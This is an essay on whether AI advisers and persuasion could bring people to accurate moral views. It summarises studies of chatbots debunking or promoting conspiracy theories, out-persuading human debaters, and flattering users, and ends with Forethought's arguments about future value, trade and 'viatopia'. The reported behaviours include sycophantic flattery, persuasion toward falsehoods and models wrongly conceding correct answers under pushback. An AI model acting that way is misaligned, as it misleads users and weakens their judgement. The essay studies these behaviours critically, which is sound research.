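Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether AI can correct false beliefs, because many psychologists have thought that people hold them to meet emotional needs and so ignore evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory and why they accepted it. Some then discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, while others talked to the model about something unrelated.

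The conversations reduced belief in the conspiracy theory by about 20%. The effect was still there two months later, and people also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false. Costello told Carnegie Mellon University, in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, that the results were cause for optimism about people's willingness to change their minds in response to good arguments.

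Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice in *Science*, the journal that published the study, says that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that correcting these errors left the results essentially the same, and *Science* was still evaluating the corrections when it issued the notice. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted the corrected data in September 2026. In those data, the main analyses cover 2,044 people and the reduction is still about 20%.

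Old conspiracy theories are easier to rebut because a lot of evidence against them has already been published. A follow-up by Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied theories about events that had just happened. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the 1,514 participants believed theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. New Atlas reports that chatbots could counter such theories even while investigators still knew little.

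This is good evidence that AI can correct factual errors, even some that people hold stubbornly. Correcting them would reduce moral disagreement only where the disagreement depends on those errors.

### Persuasion in either direction

Chatbots may be just as good at persuading people of false beliefs as at talking them out of them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for it or against it. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory, and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions.

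If equal numbers of people talked to each kind of chatbot, their average belief would hardly change. In a later study, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against the theories, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for them, so the average person would have moved about 3 points toward the truth. An automated check classified 91% of the theories as false, so a model can probably mislead people to some extent just by choosing which true facts to mention.

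An instruction to be accurate would restrain a model much less in a moral argument than in a factual one. Someone can argue that only human beings matter, or that it is wrong to leave a galaxy empty, without making any claim a fact-checker could reject.

Other results also suggested that truth had an advantage. Arguments against the theories changed beliefs by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. But people whom an AI had argued into a theory found it more informative and less adversarial than others did, and their trust in AI rose more.

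*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In three of its four experiments, people rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed these ratings, compared with a neutral chat.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
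|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

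The AI systems seem to have won mostly by writing more. An average AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across kinds of persuader, human and AI, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

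The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people thought the persuader had made things up, so people could hardly tell which claims were accurate. At 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, a person hears one roughly every 23 seconds and has little time to check any of them. A change of mind under these conditions is weak evidence that someone's judgement has improved.

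Most of the effect also faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI, and from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4 for humans.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change behaviour as well as opinions. People could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation can evidently make people act, but a more lasting change would be needed for them to want to do whatever is best.

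Repeated conversations might have larger effects, for better or worse. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build the most persuasive systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If billions of people took moral advice from a few such models, those companies' choices might lead them to agree, and their agreement would then not be evidence that they had found the right view.

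### Moral advice and flattery

People also ask chatbots directly what they ought to do. In "ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment" (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for it and sometimes against. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers before asking them to judge a trolley case. Participants' judgements shifted toward the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, though about 80% said they would have given the same answer without it.

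People may also think highly of such advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers to everyday dilemmas with those of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. This gives some reason to think people will listen to AI advisers. But the ratings measure how good the advice seems, and an adviser can raise them by agreeing with whoever asks.

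Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, which creates an incentive to flatter users. In "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people, and models trained to predict their ratings, sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

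Flattery from AI can affect moral judgement. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence", found that eleven leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

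Forethought worries that people will deliberately choose advisers who share their premises. The experiments suggest that people may get such advisers without choosing them, because companies compete for users and users prefer agreement. The incentive is strongest in ethics, where bad advice is harder to detect. Someone whose chatbot flatters her about her tax return will eventually lose money, but if it wrongly tells her she treated her brother well, she may never find out.

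Companies can reduce flattery, and some users may pay for honest criticism, as some people pay for a demanding coach. An AI adviser could also give the strongest case against a user's view by default. But if users can turn this feature off, the people who most need the criticism may be the first to do so.

### What AI models themselves judge

If AI advisers all recommended the same moral view, people who took their advice might come to agree even if they would never have done so on their own. Whether this would be good news depends on why the advisers agreed.

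"Utility Engineering" (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. The researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. More capable models were more consistent, and their preferences were more similar to each other's.

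Some of these preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. No company would have chosen this deliberately, so it presumably arose by accident during training.

The growing similarity between models is little evidence that they are converging on the right views, as optimists hope. Developers train them on much the same text from the internet and then adjust them in similar ways, so the models could agree even if their shared views were wrong.

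If *n* advisers are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their opinions is only as informative as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent opinions. Ten advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as about 1.2 independent advisers, and adding a thousand more would not raise that number above 1.25. A better test would compare models that learned from very different texts, such as the writings of separate civilizations, to see whether reasoning led them to agree.

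Critics also doubt that the preferences are real. In "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that small changes in a question's format can greatly change the values a model appears to have. They re-examined the finding about lives in different countries and reported that GPT-4o mostly treated the lives as equal when it could choose a neutral answer. If so, the forced choice produced much of the apparent bias. Defenders of the original method can reply that forcing a choice reveals preferences that models have learned to hide, as it may with people. But a model that regards two options as equal would still have to pick one, and small quirks could decide which.

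In other tests, models agreed most on questions where people also agree. Nino Scherrer and colleagues (2023) gave 28 language models hundreds of moral scenarios. Most models chose the common-sense action when it was obvious, and most were uncertain in the ambiguous cases. However, several commercial models had clear preferences even in those cases, and these models tended to agree with each other. Jared Moore and colleagues (2024) found that large models answered fairly consistently when a question was reworded or translated, but less consistently on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

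Models also have some human weaknesses in a stronger form. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of Americans on moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most were also biased toward answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded a question to make "no" mean the opposite action. The earlier experiments on order found that philosophers' judgements also depend partly on how cases are presented. An adviser with the same weakness would give people different advice depending on how they asked.

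A reliable adviser should be persuaded by good arguments but not by bad ones. Early chatbots gave in too easily. Sharma and colleagues found that when a user said an answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, one model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly. Newer models are much more capable, and developers could train them to resist this kind of pressure. But researchers could measure this failure only because the questions had known answers. If a model keeps a moral view through a long argument, nobody can tell from that alone whether it has good judgement or is just stubborn.

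### Whether AI will be worse at philosophy than at science

The same difficulty affects training AI systems to reason about ethics. Wei Dai, who also questioned the strategy-stealing assumption, has warned for years that AI could be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at other subjects. Training requires either an enormous number of good examples or quick, easy feedback. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, and a computer can check a formal proof, but no similar test exists for an answer about population ethics. Dai also thinks people understand too little about how philosophical reasoning works to teach it to a machine.

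He thinks the gap could do harm even if AI becomes somewhat better at philosophy. A civilization might gain powerful technology, and very effective ways to manipulate people, long before it gained the wisdom to handle them. AI systems could even slow philosophy down by producing plausible bad arguments faster than anyone could refute them, or by convincing people that their own bad ideas are good.

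The opposing argument is that philosophy requires only thought. Faster thinking speeds up only part of a biologist's or engineer's work, because biologists must wait for cells to grow and engineers must build prototypes. On this view, AI should speed up philosophy more than experimental science, though perhaps less than mathematics or programming, and current systems already reason about philosophy fairly well.

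This argument makes a persuasive case that there will be more moral thought, but it assumes that the additional thought will be good enough. Suppose that AI systems produce 1,000 new moral arguments, of which 10 are sound, and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones. They will accept 9 sound arguments and 198 unsound ones, so only about 4% of the accepted arguments will be sound. Producing ten times as many arguments would not change that percentage. If reviewers accepted only 1% of the unsound arguments, as they might in a subject where proofs are easy to check, nearly half of the accepted arguments would be sound. Progress in philosophy therefore depends heavily on better ways to judge arguments. AI systems might help develop them, but only if people can tell whether the help is any good.

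Moorhouse takes a position between the two. He sees no strong reason why an AI system could not reason about morality as genuinely as humans do. But he agrees that skills are much easier to train when they have plenty of uncontroversial right answers, and he thinks it reasonable to worry that a system might instead learn to tell people what they want to hear.

The dispute affects when it would be most useful to slow down AI development. Dai favours a pause now, so that people can work out how to make AI systems philosophically competent before those systems transform the world. Others who take the problem seriously would rather pause later, when AI is capable enough to help solve it, and one estimate is that a later pause could be ten times as useful. They also worry that an early pause might achieve little and make people less willing to accept another. Dai answers that an early pause could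 set a precedent for later ones. He adds that waiting for AI to help assumes it will be good at philosophy, where he expects it to be weak.

Developers could test part of this disagreement by giving AI systems only what people knew before a hard question was settled, and seeing whether the systems reached the right answer. For example, philosophers and mathematicians argued for decades about whether mathematics could prove its own consistency, until Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 gave an answer that almost everyone accepts. A system that reached his conclusion after learning only from earlier texts would have shown skill at an abstract problem. But a proof settled that question, and people may never find proofs that settle what makes a future good.

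## How many people must hold accurate moral views and act on them

If AI advisers cannot prove which moral view is correct, they may persuade only some powerful people. Whether that is enough depends on which force is supposed to lead a civilization to a near-best future. In the table, shares of people are weighted by their power.

| Force | Who must hold accurate moral views | Who must act on them | What everyone else must do |
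|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Most people | Most people | Leave the best futures open in the meantime |
| AI advice | Most people, though they may learn them from AI systems | Most people, by asking for the advice and following it | Build advisers that reason well about ethics |
| Trade, if most people are easy to satisfy | A minority, perhaps as small as one in a million | The same minority | Sell what they don't need, keep their promises, and make no threats |
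| Trade, if most people always want more | A group that owns about half of all resources, unless there is an excellent hybrid good | The same group | Keep their promises and make no threats |
| Competition | Nobody at the start | Nobody | Compete under conditions that happen to reward the right values |
| Self-interest | Nobody, though people must know what is good for themselves | Nobody | Want things for themselves that add up to a near-best future |

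People count toward the shares for reflection, advice and trade only if they hold accurate moral views and act on them. If 20% of those with power reach accurate views and a quarter of them care enough to act, only 5% count. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's trading scenario, the minority must also want to spend most of its resources on promoting the good. Billionaires now give away about 6% of the assumed return on their wealth. If all 20% acted but spent only 6% of their resources on promoting the good, 1.2% of all resources would go to that purpose.

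Competition and self-interest would be the easiest routes to a near-best future if they worked, since they don't require anyone to care about the good. But if only a narrow range of futures is near-best, reaching one without trying would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something explained it. Forethought imagines a ship whose crew care only about their wages but still reach the right island, as long as they are paid only for doing their jobs. This works because the person paying them wants to reach the island. If nobody in a civilization aims at the good, nobody will arrange rewards that lead selfish people to produce it, so the explanation would have to come from the nature of value itself.

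### How small the minority can be

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer one person in a million as a rough lower limit on how many must hold accurate moral views and act on them, but they do not derive this figure. If everyone has equal power, that is about 8,000 people today. One person who controlled a millionth of the world's resources would count for as much as all 8,000.

If a civilization can reach 100,000 galaxies, a minority with a millionth of all resources would own a tenth of one galaxy. That might be enough to buy nearly all the others if nobody else wanted them. But if another group owned 1% of all resources and wanted as many galaxies as possible for shrines to its leader, it could outspend the minority 10,000 to one. If the two groups divided the galaxies in proportion to what they could spend, the minority would get about ten.

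So if the correct view is linear, its success depends mainly on its share among people with linear preferences, who always want more. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a rough guess that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind.

The guess implies that about one person in ten has linear preferences, if all altruists do. In a group of 1,000 people with *N* equal to 100, 100 people would have linear preferences, including 10 altruists. If the other 900 were willing to sell their distant galaxies, and everyone had similar resources, the altruists could end up with about a tenth of the galaxies instead of a hundredth. To get half the galaxies, altruists would need to be about 5% of the population.

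The factor of ten could be larger. Hardly anyone today has values that depend on how many galaxies people use, and those who have them are unusually likely to be altruists. If 2% of people had linear preferences, altruists who made up 1% of the population would be half of that group. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect linear preferences to become more common, because reflection may lead people toward them and very rich people will have satisfied most of their other wants. If half of all people had linear preferences, the same altruists would be only 2% of that group.

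Altruists also disagree with each other. If only a tenth of them reached the correct view, that view's share would fall from 10 in *N* to 1 in *N*, and the advantage of having few rivals would disappear. The guess therefore depends on a good deal of convergence among altruists, even though the trading scenario was meant to need less of it.

### What happens when few people have power

A minority with accurate views can trade only if some of its members have power. If a handful of people control everything, probably none of them has accurate views. But a small group of rulers is more likely than a large one to contain an unusually large share of people with good values. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's post pointed out, and MacAskill agreed, that concentrating power in randomly chosen people makes the outcome more variable, and that this lowers the outcome's average value only if each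 increase in the minority's share of power adds less value than the one before.

Suppose 5% of people have good values, and the future achieves a fraction of the maximum possible value equal to the square root of those people's share of power. This represents a world where trade greatly helps small minorities. If everyone has equal power, the future achieves √0.05, or about 22% of the maximum. If one person chosen at random holds all the power, there is a 5% chance of the maximum and a 95% chance of nothing, which averages to 5%.

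| Number of equal rulers, chosen at random | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 100 | 22% |
| Everyone | 22% |

In this example, most of the loss comes from having very few rulers, and a hundred rulers do almost as well as equal power for everyone. More rulers are needed when good values are rarer. If only one person in a million had good values, equal power for everyone would achieve 0.1% of the maximum, and a hundred randomly chosen rulers would achieve about a hundredth of that on average.

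Other curves give very different results. If value is proportional to the minority's share, spreading power and choosing one random ruler both achieve 5% on average. If the correct view is satiable and needs only a thousandth of all resources, spreading power achieves the maximum, while one random ruler still averages 5%. But if value grows with the square of the minority's share, as it might for someone who thinks one enormous mind is worth far more than many small ones, spreading power achieves only 0.25%, less than the 5% average from one random ruler.

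Moorhouse suggested that spreading power might help even when value is proportional to resources, because each group would have more partners to trade with, but he said he had not worked this through. He also thought that more actors might mean more people able to cause harm, a problem that the square-root curve does not include.

People who seize total power are also probably more ruthless than average. If people with good values were half as likely as others to end up in charge, the chance of a good ruler would fall from 5% to about 2.6%.

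Concentrated power would matter much less if nearly everyone's values improved with reflection. If 80% of people would come to have good values, a single ruler chosen at random would achieve 80% of the possible value on average, and equally shared power would achieve 89% under the square-root curve. Someone confident in widespread convergence can therefore be fairly relaxed about a world dictator. But the dictator would still have to be willing to reflect, and nobody could force him to.

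### Estimates of the future's value

MacAskill has estimated how good the future will be on average, if civilization survives, as a share of the best feasible future. According to Forethought, his estimate was below 1% in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Some of the arguments about convergence and trade then led him to raise it to nearly 10%, but after analysing them in more depth he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

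MacAskill describes the latest figure as his best guess. He keeps it low because the target is narrow and he doubts there will be widespread convergence, but above 1% because he hopes a minority will reach the right view and trade for what it wants. Suppose this requires the minority to reach the right view, have some power, be able to make reliable deals, and avoid destructive threats. If each has an independent 50% chance, all four happen about 6% of the time. At 70% each, the total is 24%, and at 30% each, it is less than 1%. MacAskill did not calculate his estimate this way, but the example shows how modest disagreements about each step could produce very different totals.

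The difference between 1% and 10% matters for deciding what to work on. With an 80% chance of survival, perfecting the future after survival would gain 396 times as much as guaranteeing survival if the estimate is 1%, 76 times as much if it is 5%, and 36 times as much if it is 10%. There is more to gain from flourishing in all three cases, but the difficulty of improving flourishing relative to survival would have to be much greater at 1% than at 10% to make survival the better priority.

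The estimate's largest gap is that it sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill says his draft work on moral uncertainty gives harms about four to ten times as much weight as goods. If 1% of all resources went to the worst possible harms, and those resources could otherwise have produced the best possible goods, the harms would subtract 4 to 10 points, which could cancel the entire estimate. MacAskill expects people to create harms less often than they miss opportunities to create goods. He suspects that work on making good futures better is generally more valuable than work on preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain.

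Some moral views are even more sensitive to harms. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a post summarising Forethought's case for the narrow target, discusses views that limit the value of goods and the badness of harms separately. On a natural version of these views, a future would lose most of its possible value if even one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources went to harms. These views are controversial, but anyone who gives them much weight should be more pessimistic than MacAskill.

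A reader of the post questioned the scale. Forethought defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, so some futures are better than the "best" one, and the reader wondered whether they might contain much of the expected value. If one future in 100,000 were a million times better than the one at the 99.99th percentile, it alone would add ten times the value of the "best" future to the average. Nobody knows whether such futures are possible. MacAskill's percentages make sense only if the scale does not extend far beyond 100%.

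### Planning for convergence

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people who don't know how far moral views would converge should act mostly as if convergence is broad, meaning that a fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AI systems would agree.

Their argument uses the earlier comparison between seeking power and working on survival. If hardly anyone converges, someone with a billionth of all power who becomes a hundred times as powerful adds about 0.000001 of the maximum value to the future. This assumes her influence is ten times her share of power, because she might affect major decisions or gain from trade. If there is broad convergence and flourishing is at 10%, each increase in the chance of survival adds a tenth as much to the future's expected value. She can then match the gain from seeking power by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000.

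How confident she must be in broad convergence depends heavily on how much one person can reduce the risk of extinction, and any figure for that is a guess. Suppose a life's work would raise the chance of survival by one in 10,000. Under broad convergence, that would gain her 0.00001, ten times what seeking power would gain if hardly anyone converged. If these are the only two possibilities, and each strategy is useless in the other case, she should work on survival as long as she thinks broad convergence is more than about 9% likely. If she could raise the chance of survival by only one in a million, she would have to think it more than about 91% likely.

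MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the argument also fails for people who are already extremely powerful. Suppose a ruler with a thousandth of all power could raise his share to a hundredth. If hardly anyone converges, he gains about 0.009 of the maximum by his own standards. To gain as much under broad convergence, he would have to raise the chance of survival by nine percentage points. So the argument is weakest for the people whose restraint would do the most good.

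"The maximum" also means different things in the two cases. It is whatever this particular person would want after reflection if hardly anyone converges, and something many different minds would agree on if convergence is broad. She may not care equally about the two. MacAskill says he would probably care more about the case with broad convergence, because his reflective preferences would be more likely to extend to the whole cosmos. If there is little convergence, he expects them to be closer to ordinary common sense. He and Moorhouse call this reason much more debatable, and someone with different preferences could draw the opposite conclusion.

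Carl Shulman, who has written widely on the long-term effects of AI, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He was responding to Forethought's idea that a future's value may be the product of many factors. If so, he argued, people who improve one factor will still live in a world that gets many others wrong. They might multiply the future's value by ten and still be far from the best outcome.

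If 100 factors each score 0.5, their product is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>, and perfecting one factor only doubles it. Shulman thinks people can do far more good in a world where better knowledge, bargaining and wealth would lead civilization to get nearly everything right. In such a world, they might prevent a disaster that would stop this, such as a permanent dictatorship under an erratic ruler.

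MacAskill replied in the same discussion that this depends on the number of factors. With five factors at 0.5, the product is about 0.03, and raising one to 1 adds about 0.03. People could also improve several factors together, or help a civilization that already has all but one factor right. If four factors score 1 and the fifth scores 0.1, raising the fifth to 1 increases the value from 10% to 100%.

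He accepted Shulman's reasoning where a good future is likely because people will converge on the right views. But he thought it failed where a good future is likely because the correct moral theory is easy to satisfy. Comparing those cases requires comparing the stakes on different moral theories, and it would be a mistake to assume that the best future is worth the same amount on every theory.

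Broad convergence is still possible, and that is a good reason not to give up on other people's reflection. The calculations don't show that convergence is likely, but they are consistent with spending much of one's effort on making it easier.

### Keeping the options open

People can help a civilization converge on a near-best future without knowing what that future would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate state, which he calls "viatopia", from which a society is likely to reach such a future. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will give her more choices.

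MacAskill contrasts this with designing a perfect society and trying to build it. People in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society was, and later generations have often found their ideas appalling. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when superintelligent AI may create many enormous problems at once. For example, it doesn't help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser first.

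MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", in which a civilization makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what the best society would be. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia. To describe viatopia more generally, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want. He suggests that a society might have primary goods too, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid wars and make beneficial trades. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, including open options, people who are able and willing to reflect, and debates in which better arguments win over time. He presents the list as provisional.

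Viatopia requires most people only to accept that they might be wrong and that nobody should make irreversible choices yet, which is less demanding than holding accurate moral views. Even this may be hard to agree on. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked how the companies building AI and the people it affects would reach agreement before irreversible changes begin. In an online reply, Charbel Raphael suggested combining a shared viatopian culture with local experiments in different ways of living and a budget for urgent problems. He thought the shared culture would be the hardest part, because shared values usually emerge from history rather than design. But he pointed to the United Nations Charter as evidence that countries can agree on some things without becoming alike.

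Keeping some options open also requires closing others with rules that everyone must obey. If any group may send probes to distant galaxies whenever it likes, the fastest may decide how those galaxies are used before anyone has finished reflecting. MacAskill wants such rules to be hard to overturn, but that would also make them hard to correct if their designers had made a mistake. And if a single government enforced them, it might have so much power that everything depended on its willingness to give some of it up.

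Another reader wondered whether a society should stay in this condition forever, always treating its answer to how people should live as provisional. That would protect it from committing to a mistake. But on a linear view, unused galaxies are a loss, so a civilization that never felt sure enough to use them would also miss most of what it could have achieved.
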